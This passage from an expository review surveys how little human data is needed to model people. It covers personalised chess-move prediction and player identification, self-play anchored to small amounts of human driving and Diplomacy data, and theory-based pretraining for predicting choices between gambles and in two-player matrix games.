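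Researchers have barely tested how little human data an anchor can be trained on. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which extends anchored search in Hanabi, lists the large amount of data the anchor needs as the method's main limitation. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, training anchors on different numbers of recorded driving scenarios and then penalising a self-play policy for departing from them. But the penalty applies while the policy is learning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much search at prediction time could achieve with an anchor trained on little data.

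## Predicting one person from a few games

A population model treats all players of a given rating alike. But two players rated 1500 may prefer different openings, and one may overlook knight forks while the other misplays endgames. To build an individual model, researchers start from a population model and train it further on one player's moves. This took at least 5,000 of the player's games in 2022 and about 20 by 2025.

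### Retraining the whole network

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained a separate copy on each player's own games. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, could change every parameter in the network. Starting from a Maia for a different rating made little difference, but starting from random settings made the predictions much worse. Even for players with over 10,000 recorded games, their own games were not enough to replace what Maia had learned from other people.

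The table compares each player's own model with the unmodified Maia nearest the player's rating.

| Player's games | Nearest Maia | Player's own model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The gain reached 4 to 5 points only with 20,000 games or more, and fine-tuning on 1,000 games did harm. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the network learned quirks of the training games that didn't recur in the test games. This is likely because each network trained on about 7.5 million positions, counting repeats, however many games the player had. With 1,000 games, a network trained on the same 32,000 or so positions more than 200 times. Stopping earlier might have avoided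 the harm, but wouldn't necessarily have produced a gain.

With enough data, the individual models did better in every phase of the game and on moves of every quality, including serious blunders. Memorised positions explain little of this, because by the fifteenth move almost none of the test positions had appeared in training.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* reports that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. It describes Maia4All, a system designed for players with fewer games.

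### Borrowing from similar players

Maia4All starts from Maia-2, which represents each of 11 rating groups by a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. It adapts to a newcomer in three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** The researchers chose 1,100 *prototype players*, the 100 most active at each of the 11 rating levels, and gave each one a personal vector in place of the group's. They then trained these vectors and the whole network on up to about 2,500 games per prototype. This taught the network how predictions should change from one individual to another.
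2. **Matching.** A second network learned to tell which prototype had played a given set of moves. When it receives a newcomer's games, it estimates how closely the newcomer resembles each prototype. A weighted average of the most similar prototypes' vectors becomes the newcomer's starting vector.
3. **Fitting.** Further training adjusts the newcomer's 128 numbers to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. Nothing else in the network changes.

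The researchers tested this on 2,048 later moves by each of 110 players who weren't prototypes. Twenty games contain about 800 of a player's moves.

| Method | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, no personal data | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Vector fitted without enrichment | 51.89% | 51.93% | 51.96% | 51.95% |
| Enriched, vector starts from rating | 52.49% | 52.79% | 52.98% | 53.08% |
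| Enriched, vector starts from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.34% | 53.48% | 53.65% |

Twenty games gave 80% of the improvement from 500 games. Without enrichment, the same 20 games added 0.43 points instead of 1.76, and more games barely helped. Maia-2 had learned to respond to differences in skill, so no setting of its 128 numbers could represent much else about a player.

Matching alone isn't enough either. When the researchers used the starting vector without fitting it, accuracy with 20 games was 51.67%, 0.2 points above Maia-2. Most of the gain came from fitting the vector to the newcomer's moves, which worked well because the other two steps had prepared the network and provided a good starting point.

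Fitting so few numbers also limits overfitting. When the researchers trained the whole network as well, accuracy fell to 52.97% with 20 games but rose to 53.95% with 500. Choosing between simple noise models and more flexible ones involves the same trade-off.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* describes Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than fine-tuning, because it gains about as much from 20 games as fine-tuning did from 5,000. The comparison is fair for a gain of about 1.8 points, although the two studies tested different players. It doesn't extend to larger gains. Fine-tuning added 5.2 points for players with 40,000 games, while increasing Maia4All's data from 20 games to 500 added only 0.43 points.

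The researchers also simulated newcomers by taking players with long records and hiding most of their games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that players with many games tend to settle into stable habits, while those with few are more variable and less distinctive. Twenty games by someone who has played only 20 may therefore be less informative than 20 taken from a long record.

### How much a personal vector adds

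Another test confirms that fitting a vector to a player improves predictions little when the network was trained only to distinguish skill levels. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted vectors for 16 chess champions and left the rest of Maia-2 unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, even though many of the champions' games were available to learn from.

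Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of personal style because people vary their own moves, so they compare the overall mix of moves that a model and a player make. By this measure, adding search brought their model closer to the champions, but it also made the model much worse at predicting their next moves, with accuracy falling to 26.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the search may simply have smoothed out the model's mix of moves.

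Carlson gave Matilda, the system that adjusts Maia-3's predictions, a vector of just 32 numbers per player. Carlson first trained vectors for nearly 7,000 strong players, then fitted new ones for players rated 1000 to 2500 without changing anything else. For players whose games Matilda had never seen, the effect on log loss was:

| Player's recorded decisions | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.79% (worse) |
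| About 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.29% |
| 500 | 0.94% |

A personal vector therefore starts to help slightly after about 60 decisions, or two games. One percent of Matilda's usual log loss is about 0.01 nats per move. For players rated above 2500, the vectors didn't change accuracy, which stayed at 62.8%. Maia4All cut log loss by about 3.5% with 20 games, perhaps because enrichment retrained the whole network, or because Maia-2, unlike Maia-3, takes only the current board as input and so had more room to improve.

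With each player's full training record, the reduction was 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson attributes this to weaker players choosing from a wider range of moves, which leaves more room for personal preference. Among players above 2500, the benefit was largest in the opening and disappeared when they had under ten seconds left.

Some of this gain may not be specific to the individual. Carlson also started each newcomer from the average vector of players in the same 250-point rating band. This cut log loss by 0.81% before the system had seen any of the newcomer's moves, nearly matching the reduction from 500 of the player's own decisions with a blank start. Since the original vectors came from strong players, much of the benefit for weaker ones may come from learning how club players in general differ from experts.

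Larger gains seem to require both more games and more shared parameters. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained a set of small add-ons to a chess network and gave each player 256 numbers that control how strongly each add-on acts. Across 47,864 players, who had a median of 3,479 games, this raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. That is within about a percentage point of fine-tuning a separate network for each player, with roughly 1% of the computation. In the car-football video game Rocket League, the same method raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%.

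### Recognising who is playing

Individual models can also identify an unknown player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran the models of 400 players on a set of games and chose the player whose model predicted the most moves. With 100 games, they named the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 99% when they used only the player's blunders, so people's mistakes are highly distinctive.

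The unknown player supplied only 100 games, but each of the 400 models was trained on a player with at least 20,000. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues removed the need for so many games per candidate. They trained a network to turn each game into a vector, so that games by the same person have similar vectors. To identify someone, their method averages the vectors of the unknown player's games and picks the candidate whose average is most similar. With 100 known games per candidate and 100 by the unknown player, it was right 98% of the time among 2,844 candidates, including for players whose games were not used in training.

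Much of this accuracy comes from the opening. A simple method that recorded only each player's first five moves identified 93% of the players. Without the first 15 moves, the network's accuracy fell to 86%, and it was 54% among 41,184 candidates and 31% on top-ranked players. Players can therefore partly disguise themselves by changing their openings. When the researchers split one player's games as White by first move, the two sets looked as different as games by two different people.

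Maia4All's matching network needs fewer games from the unknown player. Given 20 games, it picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. But the candidates were Maia4All's prototype players, so the network had already trained on up to 2,500 games by each of them.

### Why identifying someone is easier than predicting them

Identifying a player can be easier than predicting their moves, because identification combines evidence from many moves. Suppose that a player's own model predicts 55% of their moves and someone else's model predicts 50%. Over one game of 40 moves, the player's own model makes two more correct predictions on average. If the models' successes are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is about 4.5, so the other model often does better. Over 100 games, the average lead is 200 and the standard deviation is only about 45, so the player's own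 model almost always does better, even though it still predicts only 55% of the moves.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues proved a cautious version of this. If a model's accuracy is *p* on other players and *p*(1 + ε) on its own, and moves are independent, then the right model among *n* will win with probability at least 1 − δ after

24/ε² × (ln *n* + ln(1/δ)) moves.

With 400 candidates, accuracies of 50% and 55%, and a 90% chance of success, the total is about 19,900 moves. In the experiment, 100 games, or around 4,000 moves, were more than enough.

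In *Amadeus*, each of the eight grandmasters' own vectors predicted that player's unseen moves better than any of the other seven did. But it improved on a generic model of elite players by only about 0.007 nats per move, which is like raising a move's probability from 50% to 50.3%. Its average advantage over the wrong vectors was even smaller, about 0.004 nats per move. Over the roughly 5,900 test moves per player, that smaller advantage adds up to 26 nats, making the whole record over 100 billion times as probable under the right vector as under a typical wrong one. A system can therefore identify a player with near certainty and still predict their next move hardly better than a generic model does.

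Small individual differences can still help forecast broad patterns. *Amadeus* also simulated games between pairs of these grandmasters, after withholding every real game between any two of them. In one version, the distance between the simulated and real mixes of openings fell from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight vectors to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. However, the forecasts of who would win barely improved, and part of the apparent gain in openings comes from having only 25 to 131 real games per pair.

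### The games that came first

A few games are enough only because these systems had already learned from millions of games by other people. Maia4All used 20 games after Maia-2's population training and further training on up to 2.75 million games by prototype players. Matilda used 60 decisions after human games had been used to train Maia-3, Matilda itself and the earlier player vectors. The network in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* trained on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players before it could recognise players who were not in its training data.

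The other people also need to be varied. When Maia4All's prototypes all came from weak players, all from average players or all from strong players, accuracy for newcomers fell. It isn't clear how many prototypes are necessary. Omi and colleagues trained their add-ons on 400 players and could identify 87.6% of 10,000 new players from 100 games, but the underlying network had learned from all 47,864 players.

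The same approach works to some extent for writing. *Learning to Imitate with Less* further trained a language model on the works of 100 authors, then adapted it to 30 obscure ones using 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) from each. Starting from what the model had learned about similar authors improved predictions for 22 of the 30, usually by a small amount. The model had already been trained on a great deal of human text before the study.

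Nobody appears to have tried fitting a personal vector to a self-play network such as Leela. Nothing in Leela's training rewarded representing how people differ, so it would probably learn even less from 20 games by one person than Maia-2 did without enrichment. Simulated players may be an alternative to other people's games for preparing a network, since Laidlaw and Dragan used them for *Overcooked*. In chess, the simulated players would need realistic habits and mistakes, which weakened engines don't have.

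## Using a little human data to choose among conventions

A little human data should help most in settings like driving or Diplomacy, where a group can do well by following any of several conventions and self-play may not settle on the one people use. There only has to be enough data to identify that convention.

### How much data identifies a convention

Picking the right one of *K* equally likely conventions takes log₂ *K* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Learning whether a country drives on the left or the right takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a glance at a road usually provides it. A few more observations guard against mistakes. If one driver in ten is on the wrong side, perhaps to overtake, each driver seen on the left multiplies the odds that the country drives on the left by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three such drivers raise the odds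 from even to 729 to 1.

The number of bits needed to identify a convention grows slowly as the number of possible conventions increases. In one game from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, a speaker uses any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. The symbols have no fixed meanings, so there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Choosing among them takes about 12.7 bits, but three observations are enough if the speaker names a different landmark each time.

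Real conventions are harder to learn because there are many of them and each applies only in certain situations. Learning *m* independent yes-or-no conventions takes only *m* bits, but one observation may tell you about just one of them. If a situation comes up in 1% of recorded scenes, you need about 300 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on how rare the situations are.

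Many conventions depend on each other, though. Where people drive on the left, they also go clockwise round roundabouts and overtake on the right. A strategist who knew the side of the road could work out the other two, because other combinations would cause crashes. It couldn't work out whether flashing headlights mean "go ahead" or "get out of the way", so it would have to observe that.

Diplomacy has many conventions of this second kind. Two players who attack a third must agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which one supports it, and the support fails unless it matches the move exactly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports training DORA, the self-play agent, twice from different random starting points. One agent from one run scored 3% to 8% against six from the other, when equal players would average 14.3%. The two runs had apparently settled on incompatible conventions,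 even though they used the same method.

### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent to learn the conventions of a group before joining it, from a small sample of the group's behaviour. In their method, agents practise with each other in simulation, and each one tries to maximise

expected reward + λ·Σ log π(a|s)

The sum covers the recorded situations *s* and the actions *a* that group members took in them, and λ sets how much weight the records get. Using only the second term would be ordinary imitation.

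A few records of human behavior can change which convention self-play settles on. For example, 11 simulated drivers might each start on a random side of the road and then all move to the majority side. Each side wins half the time. If observations of real traffic make three of the drivers start on the left, left wins whenever at least three of the other eight also start there, which happens 86% of the time. In those cases all 11 drivers end up on the left, although the data covered only three of them.

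Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a version of this for a simplified learning process in which two players take turns choosing their best response to each other. The proof covers games where following a convention more closely gives the other player more reason to follow it too. Matching the starting actions to the observed ones never removes a starting point that would have led to the right convention, and the right observation adds more such starting points.

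They then tested the method with neural networks in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to lead a new agent to the right convention. Imitating those 20 observations without self-play did not produce a good driver.
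- **Language.** In the landmark game, imitation alone could teach the speaker, who only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn how to move. Adding self-play let the listener do well with relatively few observations.
- **Stag Hunt.** Two players can each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each, but a player who reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting doesn't pay until the partner has learned to hunt, so ordinary self-play never found it. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, new agents often learned to hunt.

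In Stag Hunt, the data led agents to a better convention that self-play had missed, rather than only helping them choose among equally good ones. But in all three games the group consisted of trained agents, which had already settled on a stable convention. People are less consistent, and a human group may follow several conventions at once. Lerer and Peysakhovich also measured how many points the new agent earned with its partners, not how accurately it predicted them.

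### Thirty minutes of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied a similar idea to records of real traffic. They took 200 nine-second scenes from a data set published by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and trained a policy to imitate the movements of one car in each. The training data came to 30 minutes of driving, or about 18,000 decisions at ten per second.

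This policy then served as the anchor for self-play. Simulated cars received a reward for reaching their destinations and a KL penalty for departing from the anchor. Unlike in anchored search, the penalty applies during training, so the trained driver runs without search or the anchor.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the drivers on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the same driver controlled every car. In the other, the driver controlled one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

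| Training | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with recorded traffic | Goals reached in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The self-play driver's collision rate was 18 percentage points higher in recorded traffic than among its own copies. With the penalty, the gap was only 8 points. The imitation policy collided about as rarely in recorded traffic, but it reached its destination much less often. Thirty minutes of data therefore helped a self-taught driver fit in better, although it was too little to teach driving on its own.

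The penalty also made the driver's own actions more human. At each step, a car chooses one of 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. The self-play driver chose the recorded combination 0.20% of the time, barely more than the 0.15% expected from random guessing. The penalty raised this to 3.25%, closing 56% of the gap between self-play and imitation alone, which scored 5.61%. It closed 77% of the gap when similarity was measured by distance from the recorded path. However, Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured both on the same 200 scenes that supplied the human data, so the results don't show how well the driver would predict people in new scenes.

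### Varying the dose

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* repeated the experiment with different amounts of human data and far more self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The table shows how often the tested car caused a collision with recorded traffic in 10,000 new scenes. The comparison model learned mainly by imitation, with some further training to keep it close to the recorded driving.

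| Human driving data | Imitation model | Self-play with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

The imitation model kept improving with more data, while self-play got nearly all of its improvement from the first 30 minutes. The differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the margin of error.

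Small amounts of human data helped less on other measures. Including collisions that weren't the tested car's fault, the collision rate rose from 2.7% without human data to 3.9% with ten minutes, then fell to 2.0% with 30 minutes. Cars with the penalty also left the road more often, so the share of scenes completed without a collision or leaving the road was practically the same with 30 minutes of data (96.8%) as with none (96.7%).

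A separate benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Self-play alone scored 0.680, and 30 minutes of human data raised this to 0.725. More data didn't raise the score further, although the imitation model reached 0.755. The researchers suspect that the anchor's quality was the limit, which would make this a misspecification floor rather than a shortage of data. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a large model of human driving, but that model learned from the full Waymo training set of about 500,000 scenes.

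Much of what the drivers learned from the human data seems to have been about speed. Self-play drivers finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for those trained with the penalty. The self-play drivers were off from the recorded car by 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres sideways, and the penalty cut these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. Driving more slowly reflects a human preference that was missing from the reward. The training favoured early arrival, so slow and fast driving weren't equally good conventions to choose between. A small amount of data was enough for the drivers to learn much of this preference.

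These drivers also used information about people beyond the 30 minutes of data, because the simulated cars' starting positions and destinations in both studies came from real recordings. If a car starts in the left lane and its destination is further along that lane, the driver already has some information about which side people use. Even the drivers listed as having no human data had this information, which may be why they did so well. Developers can also supply conventions through the reward. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, an earlier system called GIGAFLOW learned natural-looking driving from self-play, but only with nine separately tuned reward terms.

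### How self-play can lose what human data taught

Another way to use human data is to train on it before self-play. The Diplomacy agent HumanDNVI-NPU started with two networks trained on human games, one to propose orders and one to judge positions. Its developers knew that self-play might move the agent away from human conventions, so they kept the network that proposed orders fixed during self-play and stopped training early. But nothing penalised the agent for choosing among the proposed orders differently from people.

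Self-play made the agent much stronger. One copy scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human data. But Jacob and colleagues found that it matched only 37.8% of people's orders, well below the rate for their imitation-learned policy.

This seems to conflict with Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof, in which human data matters only at the start. Their proof assumes that the group's convention is a Nash equilibrium, but real players make mistakes. Agents that begin by playing exactly like people can therefore gain by changing how they play, and once all the copies have changed together, they have no reason to go back to playing like people.

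Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept a penalty for departing from human play throughout self-play. They trained an anchor, a model that imitates human players, on about 46,000 online games and used an extension of piKL-hedge to choose every player's orders in the practice games. The algorithm draws the penalty weight, λ, at random in each round because some players stick closely to common habits and others look harder for the best move. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, has two versions, Diplodocus-High, trained with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low, trained with 0.0001 and 0.1.

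During training, the researchers checked how well several agents predicted orders in about 630 human games that had not been used to train the anchor. Diplodocus-High's accuracy stayed high as its play improved. DORA and an agent that started from human data but had no penalty both moved further from human play as training went on.

They also entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was.

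| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty throughout self-play | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat players who follow the anchor | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the results clearly show that Diplodocus is stronger than DORA, but not that it is stronger than BRBot or the best people.

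Diplodocus used 46,000 human games, which is a large data set, so it doesn't show that a little human data is enough for Diplomacy. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* notes that earlier work on penalised self-play, including Diplodocus, had left open how much human data the method needs. Diplomacy has many more separate conventions than the traffic game, so 20 observations would almost certainly be too few, but the number needed could still be far below 46,000 games.

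### Playing well with people and predicting them

An agent can play well with people without acting like them. When choosing orders, Bakhtin and colleagues' agent Diplodocus models all the players with penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, where a higher weight keeps play closer to human habits. After the first turn, it picks its own orders with a weight of 0.0001, so its forecast of other players stays closer to human habits than its own play does. Judging Diplodocus only by how human its moves look could therefore underestimate its knowledge of people.

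Bad predictions can also make a strong player weak. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do. In one game, it kept acting as though a neighbour would not attack.

Avoiding collisions is weaker evidence of good prediction, because a cautious driver can do it by leaving more room. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the penalised cars collided less because they anticipated others better and kept a greater distance. The tests also don't show how real drivers would respond, because the recorded cars can't react.

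Of these studies, only the one on Diplodocus tested both play with live people and prediction of their choices in new games, and it used by far the most human data. The evidence that very little human data is enough comes from agents that scored points with other agents or avoided recorded cars. More direct tests may come from the cooperative card game Hanabi. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a standard way to test how well agents cooperate with people in the game, and encourages methods that need little human data.

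## Theory as a substitute for data in predicting laboratory choices

Chess sites record millions of human decisions, but psychologists and economists usually have to pay people to make the decisions they study. Until 2019, the largest data sets on how people choose between gambles covered fewer than 300 problems. Theories about these choices go back almost three centuries, so a developer with little human data could try to compensate with theory.

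### Training on a theory's predictions

A typical problem asks people to choose between getting nothing and an even chance of winning or losing $100. Both options are worth $0 on average, so the average payoffs alone don't predict that most people prefer to get nothing.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices between gambles. Teams trained their models on 210 problems and then predicted how many people would choose each option in 60 new ones. The organisers supplied a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) as a starting point. In BEAST, people judge a gamble partly by its average payoff and partly by imagining how it might turn out. Some of this imagining is biased, for instance towards the worst outcome.

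The winning model fed BEAST's predictions and components into a machine-learning algorithm. Its equivalent number of observations was 24, meaning it predicted about as well as the average choice of 24 people. A model based on BEAST without machine learning came second, with 23. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15 and came 16th out of 20.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, found a way to build a theory into a neural network. Their method, a *cognitive model prior*, has three steps:

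1. Generate about 100,000 gambling problems and use BEAST to predict how many people would choose each option.
2. Train a network to reproduce BEAST's predictions.
3. Fine-tune the network on a small set of real human choices, changing it slowly enough that it keeps what it learned from BEAST.

The first test used an earlier competition, which had human choices on 90 problems. Four standard machine-learning methods, given only the descriptions of the gambles, predicted the share of people choosing an option with a typical error of 23 to 27 percentage points. The error was about 10 points for BEAST and about 7 for the fine-tuned network.

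Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger data set, choices13k, to measure how much human data the theory saved. It contains 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained one network that had first learned from BEAST and another that started from random settings, then tested both on the same unseen problems.

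| Share of the training data used | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in squared error from pretraining on BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, the network that started from random settings had an error of 0.039, compared with 0.016 for the pretrained one. Training the first network on all the data lowered its error to 0.0095. Pretraining on BEAST therefore gave 78% of the improvement that came from 100 times as much human data. With 4% of the data, or fewer than 10,000 choices, the pretrained network did slightly better than a random forest trained on the full set (0.0138 against 0.0141). But the benefit of pretraining shrank quickly as data increased and had practically disappeared with the full set.

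### The human data inside a theory

The true saving in human data is smaller than these figures suggest, because Plonsky and colleagues fitted BEAST's parameters to people's choices in the competition's training problems.

The form of a theory also contains information about people. Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on problems where people got no feedback. BEAST's equivalent number of observations was 15, compared with 7 for a version of prospect theory with random noise. A version without noise scored just under 1, so one person's choice would have predicted about as well. BEAST had some extra training data, but much of its advantage probably comes from the tendencies its designers chose to include, drawing on earlier research into how people respond to feedback.

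A theory is therefore a compressed form of human data. It may fit on a page or two, but it can generate any number of artificial choices. The 100,000 problems labelled by BEAST contain no more information about people than BEAST does.

Artificial choices are also a limited substitute for real ones. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to predict choices between gambles described in words. One option, for example, was described as consistent but unable to offer any surprisingly high rewards. The model's squared error was 0.0121. Adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled with BEAST's predictions to the training data raised the error slightly, to 0.0123, while adding human choices on fewer than 1,000 numerical problems lowered it to 0.0110.

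### How the ranking changes with more data

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compares families of theories on 9,831 of the problems in choices13k. In expected utility theory, people value payoffs subjectively, so a second $100 may matter less to them than the first, but they weigh each payoff by its true probability. In prospect theory, they also distort the probabilities. The most general family puts no restrictions on how people choose, so how they see one gamble can depend on the other.

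Earlier researchers wrote specific formulas for how people value money and distort probabilities. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the best formulas from the data. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned formula | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned formulas | 82.3% |
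| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Theories written by people tended to beat the learned models when data was as limited as in earlier experiments, but the order reversed with more data. The learned formula for valuing money overtook all the traditional ones after training on a quarter of the data (roughly 2,200 problems). BEAST beat every other model on small amounts of data but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew. These are real examples of the crossing learning curves described earlier for simple and flexible models.

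Even with plenty of data, theory remained useful as part of a larger model. The *mixture of theories* in the table has two formulas for valuing money and two for distorting probabilities, and a network sets the weight of each formula based on both gambles. It predicted new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. Plonsky and colleagues report that their competition winner, which combines BEAST with machine learning, outperforms deep networks on large data sets. The published version of their study, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), finds that theory can help even where it predicts poorly by itself.

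### Thousands of two-by-two games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied choices whose outcomes, unlike those of gambles, depend on what someone else does. They generated 1,208 matrix games with two options for each player and collected choices from both sides of each. The 4,673 participants each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end, which gave 93,460 decisions.

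The table shows how well different models predicted the share of people choosing each option. A model with 100% completeness predicts as well as an unconstrained network trained on the same data.

| Model | Fitted to human choices | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 0.1625 | 24% |
| One step of reasoning, noise, risk aversion | Two numbers | 0.0218 | 82% |
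| Two steps, plus beliefs about others' noise | Three numbers | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Two steps, with noise levels that vary by game | Two networks and one number | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Unconstrained network | The whole network | 0.0073 | 100% |

The 24% figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices, because it measures only the correlation between the predictions and those choices. On squared error, equilibrium did much worse than random guessing, which scored 0.0875, because it often gives one option a probability of 100% and people rarely all choose the same option. A model that predicts from the same payoffs, with only two fitted numbers, did far better. For these games, very little human data seems to be enough to turn strategic calculations into fairly good predictions.

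The unconstrained network probably leaves little room for improvement, because even a perfect forecast would have had a squared error of about 0.004. Each observed share comes from about 39 decisions, so it varies by chance.

The model that scored 96% assumes that people always reason two steps ahead. One network sets how noisy a player's own choices are in each game, and another sets how noisy the player expects the opponent's choices to be. Most of the improvement came from the first network. Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that explained the noise in players' own choices. Choices were noisier when the payoffs varied more, when finding a stable outcome took more steps of reasoning, and when a player's highest possible payoff was further above the opponent's. They were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

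A human-blind strategist could calculate all of these features from the payoffs, but it would need human data to learn how much each one matters. Together, the features explained only about a third of the variation in the estimated noise. The full model remained accurate on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, with a squared error of 0.0102.

### A network trained only on arithmetic

BEAST is a theory of how people choose, so training on it brings in information about people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) introduces a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, trained on something much less human, a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. A perfectly rational person would need these calculations to compare two gambles, or a payment now with a larger one later.

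They then froze the network and gave it the calculations for problems that people had faced. For each problem, they recorded the network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its input internally. They fitted a regression that predicts people's choices from these embeddings. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained on unseen data, for the largest data set of each kind.

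| Source of the predictions | Gambles | Money now or later |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from an untrained network | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Arithmetic, numbers spread evenly | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic, numbers with realistic frequencies | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Embeddings from Llama 3, a large language model given text | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

For gambles, training on arithmetic closed 84% of the gap between the untrained network and the one trained directly on human choices. Arithmetic-GPT learned arithmetic without human data, but it still needs human choices to predict people. Its embeddings yield predictions only through the regression, which was fitted to 90% of the human choices in each data set.

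The "realistic frequencies" also came from records of people. The probabilities followed the pattern of English phrases for probability, and the amounts of money followed debits from British bank accounts. But these frequencies added only 1 to 2 points to the results in the table, so most of the benefit came from the arithmetic itself.

These frequencies mattered more in another test, which didn't use the regression. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths reduced the embeddings of probabilities and payoffs to one dimension and plotted them. The resulting curves resembled the distortions in prospect theory, including a stronger response to losses than to gains. Networks trained on evenly spread numbers showed less of this pattern. A system that has never seen a human choice can therefore develop some human-like distortions, but its developer would still need human data to find out which of its distortions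 people share.

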